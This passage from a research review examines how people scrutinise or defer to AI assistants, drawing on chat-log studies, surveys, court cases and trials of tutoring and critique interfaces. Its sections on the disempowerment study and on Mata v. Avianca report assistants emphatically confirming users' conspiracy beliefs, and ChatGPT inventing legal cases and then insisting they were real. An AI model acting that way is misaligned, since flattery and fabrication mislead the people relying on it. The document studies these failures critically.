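| Seeking information | +8% | +8% |
| Writing | +18% | +9% |
| Practical guidance | −1% | +4% |

These differences are small. If users normally checked 10 answers for every 70 they accepted, they would check 11 when the assistant expressed doubt. For practical guidance, which probably includes questions like the pharmacist's, neither difference was reliable.

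Hedges seemed to have a larger effect in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people said they searched the web more often after a first-person hedge. A chat log would not show those searches, and many of the people who made them would count as accepting the assistant's answer. The results may therefore be compatible, because hedges may lead people to check other sources more often than to question the assistant.

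Technical help was the only topic in which users clearly challenged hedged answers less than confident ones. An assistant that says a fault may be in the cable claims less than one that says it is, so the user has less to contradict.

### Scrutiny over a whole conversation

Users question answers much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. This group included 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5% of those that began with a request for writing help. A likely reason is that users can often discover faulty code by running it, but have no similar test for a weak cover letter. Potts and Sudhof similarly found that visible complaints were most strongly associated with software development.

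After challenging one answer, users challenged the next 35% of the time, compared with 10% after accepting one. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, about three quarters of this difference remained. Most of it therefore comes from conversations in which users challenge the assistant throughout, rather than from users becoming more wary after one mistake.

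Scrutiny stayed roughly level throughout these longer conversations. This is some evidence against the idea that people become more compliant as a chat goes on, although the least patient users may have left early. The researchers did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so the result can't show whether compliance becomes a habit over months, as it must for Marcuse's argument to hold.

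Users who give more detailed instructions do not seem to check the assistant's work more closely. Anthropic's 2026 *AI Fluency Index* compares conversations in which Claude made a product, such as a document, program or interactive tool, with conversations in which it did not. When Claude made a product, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (by 14.5 points), but less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points).

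This comparison is the closest evidence in the logs on whether giving an order affects how people treat the result, but it is weak. The two groups had different tasks, and people can test a program or proofread a document without typing anything in the chat.

### What silence can hide

Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures in their WildChat sample, such as wrong answers and answers that missed what the user wanted. By its ratings, 63% of the conversations contained a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. That share falls to 50% among conversations with more than one request, so many of the users who gave no sign had made one request and left. Some of them may have left because they noticed the failure.

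The models in WildChat are old, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the same requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so this test can't show whether people would have noticed the errors. The original conversations still support the narrower claim that a user's silence is poor evidence that an answer was right.

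### Measuring the loss of one's own judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment, which is more serious than a missing challenge. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. An assistant could disempower the pharmacist by misstating her pay, by leading her to rank salary above friendships that matter more to her, or by writing a resignation letter that she sends although it doesn't express what she thinks.

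On this account, deference is not disempowering in itself, because it may leave a person's beliefs, values and actions undistorted. Losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering either. Someone who gives up navigating by the stars because she has GPS is no less empowered, unless she needed that skill to see her situation accurately or act on her values. Much of the harm that the learning experiments tested for would therefore fall outside this definition. For example, the programmers who finished their tasks without learning the Trio library would not count as disempowered.

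A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes what the patient understands about her own health. Every consultation therefore has the potential for harm, but actual harm occurs only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers her interests.

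The team took about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed the 93% that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each measure. For distorted beliefs, "severe" meant that the assistant had confirmed a delusion or made up information. For values, it meant that the user systematically left moral judgements to the assistant. For actions, it meant that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

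Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User treats the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

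The topic made a large difference. Moderate or severe potential on at least one of the first three measures appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, according to the paper (about 9.5% according to a chart in Anthropic's summary). The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all conversations. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks an assistant about her marriage.

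The ratings are least certain in the cases that matter most. To test them, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven measures. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

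False alarms also matter more when events are rare. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those it assessed, as severe for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 200, nearly half of the severe cases would be false, and a test on 50 conversations could easily miss an error that rare. On the other hand, the first model had discarded about 12% of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating on some measure, so the rates are best read as orders of magnitude.

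### Users who call the assistant "Master"

Sharma and colleagues use the term authority projection for cases in which a user treats the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. In the severe cases, users called the assistant "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. This is the closest behavior in the logs to obedience, although these users had asked the assistant to tell them what to do. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm were more common when the authority projection was more severe.

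The measure also picked up other things. Across the moderate and severe cases, the AI's most common role was an expert or mentor, which may be no more worrying than trusting a good teacher. In the next most common, users made the AI call *them* master, the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Some cases involved sexual role-play or a joking comment in computer code. This was also the only measure with more severe ratings than moderate ones. Opus may have based its ratings more on dramatic titles than on how much judgement the user had given up.

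### Scripts that users sent and regretted

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in about 1 in 5,600, signs of actions that conflicted with the user's values. They found no signs of harm involving value judgements.

In one group of about 50 cases, users sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had written or coached, then came back upset. Some messages had led to rejection or made a quarrel worse. Users' regrets included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", although these phrases come from an AI-written summary and may not be anyone's exact words.

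Users typically asked Claude what to say or do and accepted the reply with little resistance, so Claude had not pushed its scripts on unwilling people. They still pushed back more often on these scripts than on Claude's judgments of right and wrong.

These cases show that people sometimes act on an assistant's words against their better judgement. They can't show how often sending a message an assistant wrote goes badly, because the researchers found them partly by looking for regret. The researchers would not have counted users who were happy with the message they sent, or who regretted it but never told Claude. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and these cases can't show whether they regret Claude's more often.

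False beliefs are harder to detect from what users say afterwards. Most users who seemed to have adopted a conspiracy theory or similar belief with Claude's encouragement went on believing it, so they saw nothing to regret. Claude had seldom invented these beliefs and had more often agreed emphatically with something the user already suspected, which is an extreme form of sycophancy.

### A rise over time, and higher ratings

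Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the team looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In this sample, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

The increase came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole cause. A shift towards personal topics explains at most part of it, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The mix of people who rate conversations may also have changed. For instance, if better models led fewer people to rate a chat just to complain about broken code, personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample.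 The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the trend does not establish that people in general are deferring more.

Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of the conversations they rated. On each of the three measures, the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This matters partly because developers can use such ratings in training.

The finding shows that users were not, on the whole, put off by these conversations when they rated them, but it doesn't follow that people like to be disempowered. They may have liked getting a clear answer, and some of the answers were presumably good. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply.

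Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but this is almost guaranteed because those signs included expressions of regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, so a company that relied on complaints would be unlikely to find these cases.

### Common scrutiny and rare submission

Together, the two large studies suggest that users often question assistants and rarely submit to them completely. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and about 26,000 in which the user treated it as an authority to a severe degree. One person could account for many of these conversations.

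Sharma and colleagues rated whole conversations with Claude, whereas Biswas and Lin counted replies, mostly to other companies' assistants, so the two findings are not opposite ends of a single scale. The same person could also count toward both. For example, a programmer might challenge every other answer about her code, then ask the assistant what to say to her husband and send its reply word for word.

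## Surveys, interviews and legal cases

Researchers can seldom tell from a chat log why a user accepted an answer, but they can ask the user. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of what they had used it for. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from one to five, their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task without it.

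Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. Each one-point increase in confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting it, a drop from a 60% chance to 43%, for example. Each one-point increase in self-confidence was associated with about 30% higher odds. Participants' general trust in AI made no reliable difference once the researchers controlled for their confidence in it on the particular task.

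A sensible user would also check less when the assistant is more reliable, and the survey did not test whether the answers were right. One participant who had ChatGPT make a passage sound more professional said that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant", which seems reasonable for that task. The result for self-confidence is more worrying, because people who doubt their own ability may be the least able to notice a mistake. In written comments, 58 of the 319 participants mentioned trouble inspecting the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject.

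Most participants said AI reduced the effort of thinking, but it also shifted their work from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing tasks to overseeing them. Lee and colleagues call this oversight "stewardship". A nurse, for example, had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics and then checked it against her hospital's guidelines.

This kind of oversight is narrower than critical thinking as Marcuse understood it. When participants described how they had thought critically, 125 mentioned testing an answer against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, but only six mentioned working out their goal before using the tool. The counts cover only what people chose to mention, and nobody asked the same people before they had AI, so the results don't show that the habit of questioning goals has declined.

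Some of the reasons people gave for not thinking critically had little to do with the machine. For example, a sales representative had little time to consider the results because they had to meet a daily quota or risk dismissal, and a better interface would not change that quota.

### A widely cited correlation

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and interviewed 50 of them. Heavier users of AI tools reported more cognitive offloading and had lower critical thinking scores. Younger participants used AI more and scored lower than older ones.

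The critical thinking scores come from eight questions that ask people to rate themselves, such as on how often they critically evaluate their sources or how confident they are that they can spot fake news. The paper says that it drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, but that assessment makes people solve problems. Some questions also fit their labels badly. A question about whether technology has made information faster to find counts towards offloading, although someone could agree with it and still think hard about what they found.

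The sample is also odd. Gerlich recruited people through social media, and 48.5% of them reported having a doctorate. The participant table lists nobody whose education ended at high school, yet the paper quotes two interviewees it describes as high school graduates.

The paper also gives two different figures for its main result, the correlation between AI use and critical thinking. One table puts it at −0.49 and another at −0.68. Differences in AI use would account for about 24% of the variation in critical thinking scores under the first figure and about 46% under the second. The first figure may refer to a single question about evaluating sources, since the text gives almost the same number for that question, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

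In September 2025 the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) because one table of results had duplicated another. The correction states that the conclusions are unaffected. However, the education and gender figures in the new table still match those in the old one, although one table is supposed to describe critical thinking scores and the other how often people read books, solve puzzles and do similar activities. The text also cites the critical thinking table as evidence of an effect of AI use, but that table has no row for AI use.

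UMPI's *Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, a note from a teaching centre at the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises a harsher critique of the paper, written in February 2026 by a writer named Pookins. Pookins objects to the sample, the self-ratings and the overlap between questions, and suspects that AI wrote the paper. The paper's own questionnaire and tables support the first three objections, which matter equally whether or not AI wrote it. The survey is weak evidence even for a correlation, and the size of its figures deserves little trust.

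### Students who are comfortable with technology

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a more careful survey, found a similar pattern among 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely, and those who used it more reported less engagement with their coursework. A student whose use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand why something works. The results were much the same for beginners and advanced students, and for those with more or less experience of AI.

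Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk or felt confident with computers were more prone to disengage, which surprised the researchers because teachers often encourage these traits. But in the statistical model, how much these students used AI accounted for most of this tendency. The model did not include a test of whether the same amount of use affects them more than it affects other students. The estimated differences were small, between 0.05 and 0.17 standard deviations.

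A few of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. For instance, its estimate of how trust relates to reflection through AI use is −0.39, but the range it gives for that estimate is −0.54 to −0.45. The broad pattern doesn't depend on that figure.

Another student survey, *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking*, found the opposite. Heavier users of AI reported stronger critical thinking, although the link nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how well students could use the AI's feedback. The two surveys used different questions and different students, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that whether the correlation is positive or negative may depend on whom researchers ask and how they word the questions.

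### Why a correlation can't settle the direction

Suppose one student has always disliked working through hard problems, and another has always enjoyed it. When ChatGPT appears, the first starts using it every day and the second hardly uses it. A survey a year later would show that the heavy user reflects less, although AI had changed neither of them. It would show the same result if the two had started out equally reflective and a year of heavy use had made one of them less so.

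Statistical models of survey answers don't solve this problem. Choudhuri and colleagues assume that AI use affects reflection, and their model estimates how strong the effect would be if that were true. A model built on the reverse assumption, that reflection affects AI use, could fit the same answers about as well. Both this team and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations, not causes.

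It is unclear whether people who dislike thinking use AI more. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) tested this by letting people choose whether to use AI on a set of tasks. Their enjoyment of thinking did not reliably predict their choice, but their attitude to AI did. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people who disliked thinking were more likely to overestimate how much time AI would save them, which would give them a reason to use it. These were short tasks, and a student's habits over a whole degree may differ.

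Other factors could produce the same correlation. A student who is short of time, for example, may both use AI more and reflect less. To find out how AI affects people, researchers have to assign its use at random, as in the experiments with fractions and programming, or at least measure the same people before and after they start using it.

### What is lost when people rate their own thinking

People need some critical thinking to notice when they have failed to think critically. Someone who never questions her sources may sincerely say that she usually does, because she doesn't remember the times she didn't think to. Someone who has just learned about bias may rate himself lower than before because he now notices his lapses. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, groups that judged the documents less well did not rate their own thinking lower.

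People may also answer a different question from the one the researchers asked. Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking, particularly when they were happy with the AI's answer. An editor who spends five minutes checking a draft instead of an hour writing one makes less effort, but may judge the text just as carefully.

The few studies that compare self-reports with test scores give little reason to rely on the self-reports. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) found that people's ratings of how critically they used AI explained only about 1% of the differences in their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the kind of puzzle Shaw and Nave used. This may be partly because the test also rewards numeracy and familiarity with the puzzles. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial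 Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 22 participants a questionnaire and seven reasoning problems. Those who said AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower, but with so few participants this could easily be chance.

Self-reports are better evidence of what people believe and why they act as they do than of how well they think. When one of Gerlich's interviewees says that using AI feels like losing the ability to think critically, this shows that the person is worried, perhaps justifiably, but it cannot show that the ability has declined.

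### Mata v. Avianca

Court cases involve real stakes, and a judge can require people to produce documents and explain themselves under oath. The best-known case about a chatbot began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York in 2019. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed a two-year deadline.

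According to Judge Kevin Castel's ruling of June 2023, Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He asked ChatGPT to argue this, then to provide cases that supported it, then to show him more. ChatGPT supplied cases that did not exist, and Schwartz put them in a brief. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who was licensed to appear in that court, signed the brief without checking the cases.

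In March 2023 Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases. The judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which generated text for the missing decisions. LoDuca filed these extracts in April. The judge called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish".

Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them in the standard legal databases. Like the people who asked whether there was air on the moon, Schwartz put his questions to the source of the error. An outside check would have exposed the error, but a researcher reading the log would probably still have counted his questions as scrutiny.

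He had looked for *Varghese* elsewhere and failed to find it, but told the court he had assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. Explaining away this evidence against the machine's answer is a clear example of automation bias. Unlike the pharmacist with her tax question, he was an experienced lawyer who knew how to look up a case. He had also asked the machine to support a conclusion he had already chosen. A lawyer in the survey by Lee and colleagues complained that AI tends to invent information to agree with "whatever points you are trying to make".

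Deference to ChatGPT explains only part of what the lawyers did. LoDuca deferred to Schwartz, a colleague he had known for many years. After Avianca challenged the cases, both men also had a reason not to admit the mistake. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases and misled the court. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for help was not inherently improper.

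### Counting the invented cases

Other people kept making the same mistake despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held just over 500 cases by November 2025, when several new ones were arriving each day. Even at two a day, the total would have passed 1,200 by the end of 2026. Many of the people involved were representing themselves.

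These cases prove that invented authorities reach real courts, and some show how. To work out how often people who use AI for legal work make this mistake, researchers would also need to know how many filings people had prepared with AI, including those whose writers caught the errors and those whose errors nobody noticed. The US federal district courts alone receive roughly 300,000 new civil cases a year, so even a few thousand known failures could be a small share.

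The increase is just as hard to interpret. People may have become more careless, but more of them also use AI now, and judges and opposing lawyers know to look for fake cases. Courts are also unusually good at exposing this kind of error because each side has a motive to check the other's citations, while nobody has a similar motive to check an assistant's advice about a job offer.

### The Post Office Horizon affair

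Institutions can defer to software that takes no requests in ordinary language and produces no arguments. From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Staff entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the till held less, the Post Office generally required the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch as a self-employed contractor, to make up the difference.

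In 2004 Horizon began to show shortfalls at Lee Castleton's branch in Bridlington. He phoned the Post Office's helpline 91 times, but the Post Office sued him for about £25,000. Castleton couldn't afford a lawyer, so he represented himself. In 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the losses were real. Castleton had to pay the money and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

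Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters based on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, and some went to prison. The Post Office brought about 700 of those prosecutions itself. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

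Deference is only part of the explanation here too. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors. People who defend a system they know is faulty are not deferring to it. The Post Office also had money and a reputation to protect. The judges and juries are better examples of deference, since most of them had no such interest and accepted the computer's figures over the defendant's word.

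The law encouraged them to do so. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule because it was often hard to satisfy, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence otherwise. This resembles Lange's rule for AI systems, which also makes an exception for evidence of errors. In the Horizon cases, the exception was little use to sub-postmasters because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of the errors. Helpline staff also told many callers that nobody else was having problems.

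The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025 and stopped taking submissions that April. At the end of 2025, the presumption was still in force.

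## Trials of interfaces designed to make users think

Many users trust a chat assistant's answers unless they have a reason not to, as the courts did with the Post Office's Horizon software. Designers have tried to change this by building tools that delay, criticise or withhold answers, so that users have to think before accepting them.

### Sarkar's provocateur

Sarkar (2024) argues in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* that users need to do more than look for errors in a chatbot's replies. In his example, a history professor teaching a course that questioned whether great white men drive American history asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how we should evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot replied that the general consensus saw Jefferson as a complex and contradictory figure who championed democracy and tolerance but owned hundreds of slaves. The reply contains no obvious mistake, but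 a historian would still ask questions that a reader without that training might not, such as who formed this consensus, what sources they used and what other accounts exist.

Sarkar blames the usual picture of AI as an assistant that advances a task in the direction the user has set, which presumes that the direction is right. The essay compares this to the Harvard professor Chris Argyris's example of a thermostat, which corrects a room's temperature but never questions its own setting. Sarkar would like some AI tools to act as a "provocateur" instead. Such a tool would point out weak arguments and hidden assumptions and ask whether the work was worth doing, rather than write a report or draft an email. In the Jefferson case, it could have mapped the evidence for and against its own claims, or helped the reader compare the authority of its sources.

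A provocateur would raise the questions about ends that Marcuse feared people would stop asking. For instance, it might suggest to the pharmacist that she ask the firm for better terms.

Sarkar admits that "a constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users", and suggests designs that look less like chat and more like maps, lists and other aids to thought. Another difficulty is that people who accept an assistant's recommendations without thinking may accept its objections in the same way. Sarkar reports no trial of a provocateur, but researchers have tested several features with the same aim.

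### Thinking before the answer appears

Doctors used cognitive forcing before software designers did. A checklist, a pause before a diagnosis or a requirement to rule out one alternative can interrupt a hasty judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted the idea to AI advice before today's chat assistants arrived.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it was wrong because it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, which a careful person could often spot in the photograph.

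The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- The AI's suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- The participant had to answer first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- The suggestion appeared after a 30-second wait, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, some with a note on how confident the AI was. Another group had no AI. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

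| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that users had lost because of its suggestions. On the stricter measure, which also required users to choose the best replacement, the drop in overreliance was not statistically significant.

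Forcing also made no difference to accuracy across all the meals, so it must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases, people in the forcing designs picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. On these rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time and people behaved the same way. This resembles the case of the analyst with the spreadsheet formulas, for whom checking was no longer worthwhile once the assistant improved.

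According to the paper's summary, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this is weaker than the summary suggests. On a five-point scale, people's wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.6 with these forcing designs and 3.8 without them, a gap that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The claim rests mainly on a correlation between liking or trusting the system and doing worse when it was wrong. That correlation could appear with any design, because people who trust a system tend to follow it more.

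Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing people to think mostly helps those who already enjoy effortful thinking. On the stricter measure, those people's accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove, so the evidence for unequal benefits depends on the measure.

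A chat assistant already has something like the button, because users see an answer only after they ask for it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people had to open the chat themselves and still followed most of its wrong answers. Requiring users to answer first does not always prevent mistakes either. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 often persuaded people to drop a correct first answer.

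### A delay that backfired

A longer delay can do harm when people are learning something new. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment with 334 university students who had 25 minutes to study material from an economics textbook. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, some had to study alone first, and some had no AI.

On average, access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with free access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait to use it. If the two groups were the same size, free access raised scores by about 0.33 and delayed access by about 0.13. Students with free access consulted the tutor when they ran into difficulty and built up their understanding in small steps, which the compulsory wait prevented.

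The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, in which people given thirty minutes wrote better essays if they began without the chatbot. Those people had documents they could already read and judge, whereas the economics students were trying to understand unfamiliar material. Trying a task before using the chatbot may help people who can form their own answer but waste the time of people who are stuck. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

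### Questions in place of explanations

People can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a machine is competent, even though explanations are supposed to help them catch its mistakes. In 2023 Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested whether questions would work better than explanations. Suppose someone argues that because crime fell after a new bus route opened, the route reduced crime. An ordinary AI explanation would be that the conclusion doesn't follow. The alternative would be a question, "If crime fell after the route opened, does it follow that the route was the cause?"

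In an experiment with 210 people, those who got questions were better at spotting logically flawed statements than those who got ordinary explanations or no feedback. They also expressed a stronger desire to check other sources. Both the questions and the explanations direct attention to the weak step, so the questions probably worked better because people had to finish the reasoning themselves.

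The method still depends on a machine that can find the weak step, since a question about a sound step could make someone doubt a good argument. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, presents such questions as a promising way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

### Short critiques beside the AI's suggestions

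In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) built a small version of Sarkar's provocateur. Participants used an AI tool to shortlist either bad films for a family evening or charities that had applied for grants. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the options. For 12 of the 24 participants, each criterion came with a critique of one or two sentences in a yellow box. One critique was that a criterion might exclude grants that help children indirectly.

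The critiques made some people think about things they had missed. One participant had not considered that a new charity could not yet have a record of past performance. Another wondered how many people had scored the films on Rotten Tomatoes, a review site, and gave those scores less weight. But the researchers reported only the kinds of thinking they found exclusively among people who saw critiques, so these examples illustrate how a critique can help but are weak evidence of how often that happens.

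The study found no clear overall effect from the critiques. People with critiques produced more varied shortlists, but the difference could be due to chance. They took about as many actions in the tool as people without critiques (155 versus 152) and did not report reflecting more. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

On one question, people with critiques seemed less critical of the AI than people without them. When asked whether they had considered that its suggestions could be wrong, they averaged 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for people without critiques. Drosos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overreliance on the critiques. A user might reasonably assume that a tool that points out some of its weaknesses has pointed out all the important ones. But the questionnaires had at least 30 questions, so one or two differences of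 this size could have arisen by chance.

Critiques may also lose their effect with repetition. One participant compared them to warning text that people are used to ignoring. Others said they would pay less attention when in a hurry or when little was at stake, and a participant who knew the subject said the critiques repeated what they already knew. It is sensible to pay more attention when the stakes are high, but people in a hurry may also face important decisions.

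The shortlisting task had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether critiques reduce overreliance. To test that, researchers could plant errors in the AI's suggestions and show some suggestions with relevant critiques, some with irrelevant critiques and some with none. If people rejected the wrong suggestions equally often with either kind of critique, the critiques would be working only as a general warning.

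### Tutors that withhold the answer

A tutor can also make students think by refusing to solve the problem for them. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, one group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version designed to give hints, and a third had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

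In practice sessions, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the hint-giving tutor scored roughly the same as those who had never had AI.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the comparisons in which people chose whether to ask for hints. Practice scores can also be very misleading, since more than doubling them brought no comparable gain on the exam. A student who looked only at the practice scores could reasonably think that either tool was helping.

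However, the tutors differed in more than whether they gave answers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains that the hint-giving version also included input from teachers. That input may be why its users did so much better during practice than students who could ask for answers. If it made the tutor's help more accurate, it may also account for part of the difference on the exam.

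*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a later experiment in Tennessee, in which more than 6,000 middle-school students practised on a mathematics platform with or without a tutor that avoids direct answers. Students with the tutor progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the benefit on a test a week later was small and uncertain. As in the Turkish trial, withholding answers seems better at preventing harm than at producing large gains.

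### Tennessee: a tutor that students seldom consulted

*One Click Away* mainly reports a longer trial in the same school district. In each of 18 middle schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, in remedial mathematics sessions over two school years. The platform included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, often with other practice software.

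Scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year and 0.08 in the second year. A gain of 0.08 would move an average student past about 3% of their peers. Oreopoulos and Low found that students gain about as much from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the AI tutor may have added little.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers to focus on the estimated effect of a full year of active participation, which is 0.14 standard deviations. That figure is relevant to a school deciding whether to adopt the whole programme, but it doesn't show that the AI tutor helped, because participation also includes all the ordinary practice.

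Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, but the share of sessions in which students sent a message did not detectably change.

Students could respond to Khanmigo's questions with little reasoning. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number with no explanation. Another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and about 13% were low-effort replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Oreopoulos and Low point out that a student who gives a bare answer may also be complying with the tutor's questioning. A student can answer each question while leaving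 the tutor to decide what to ask next.

### Maryland: lower grades with a tutor that few students used

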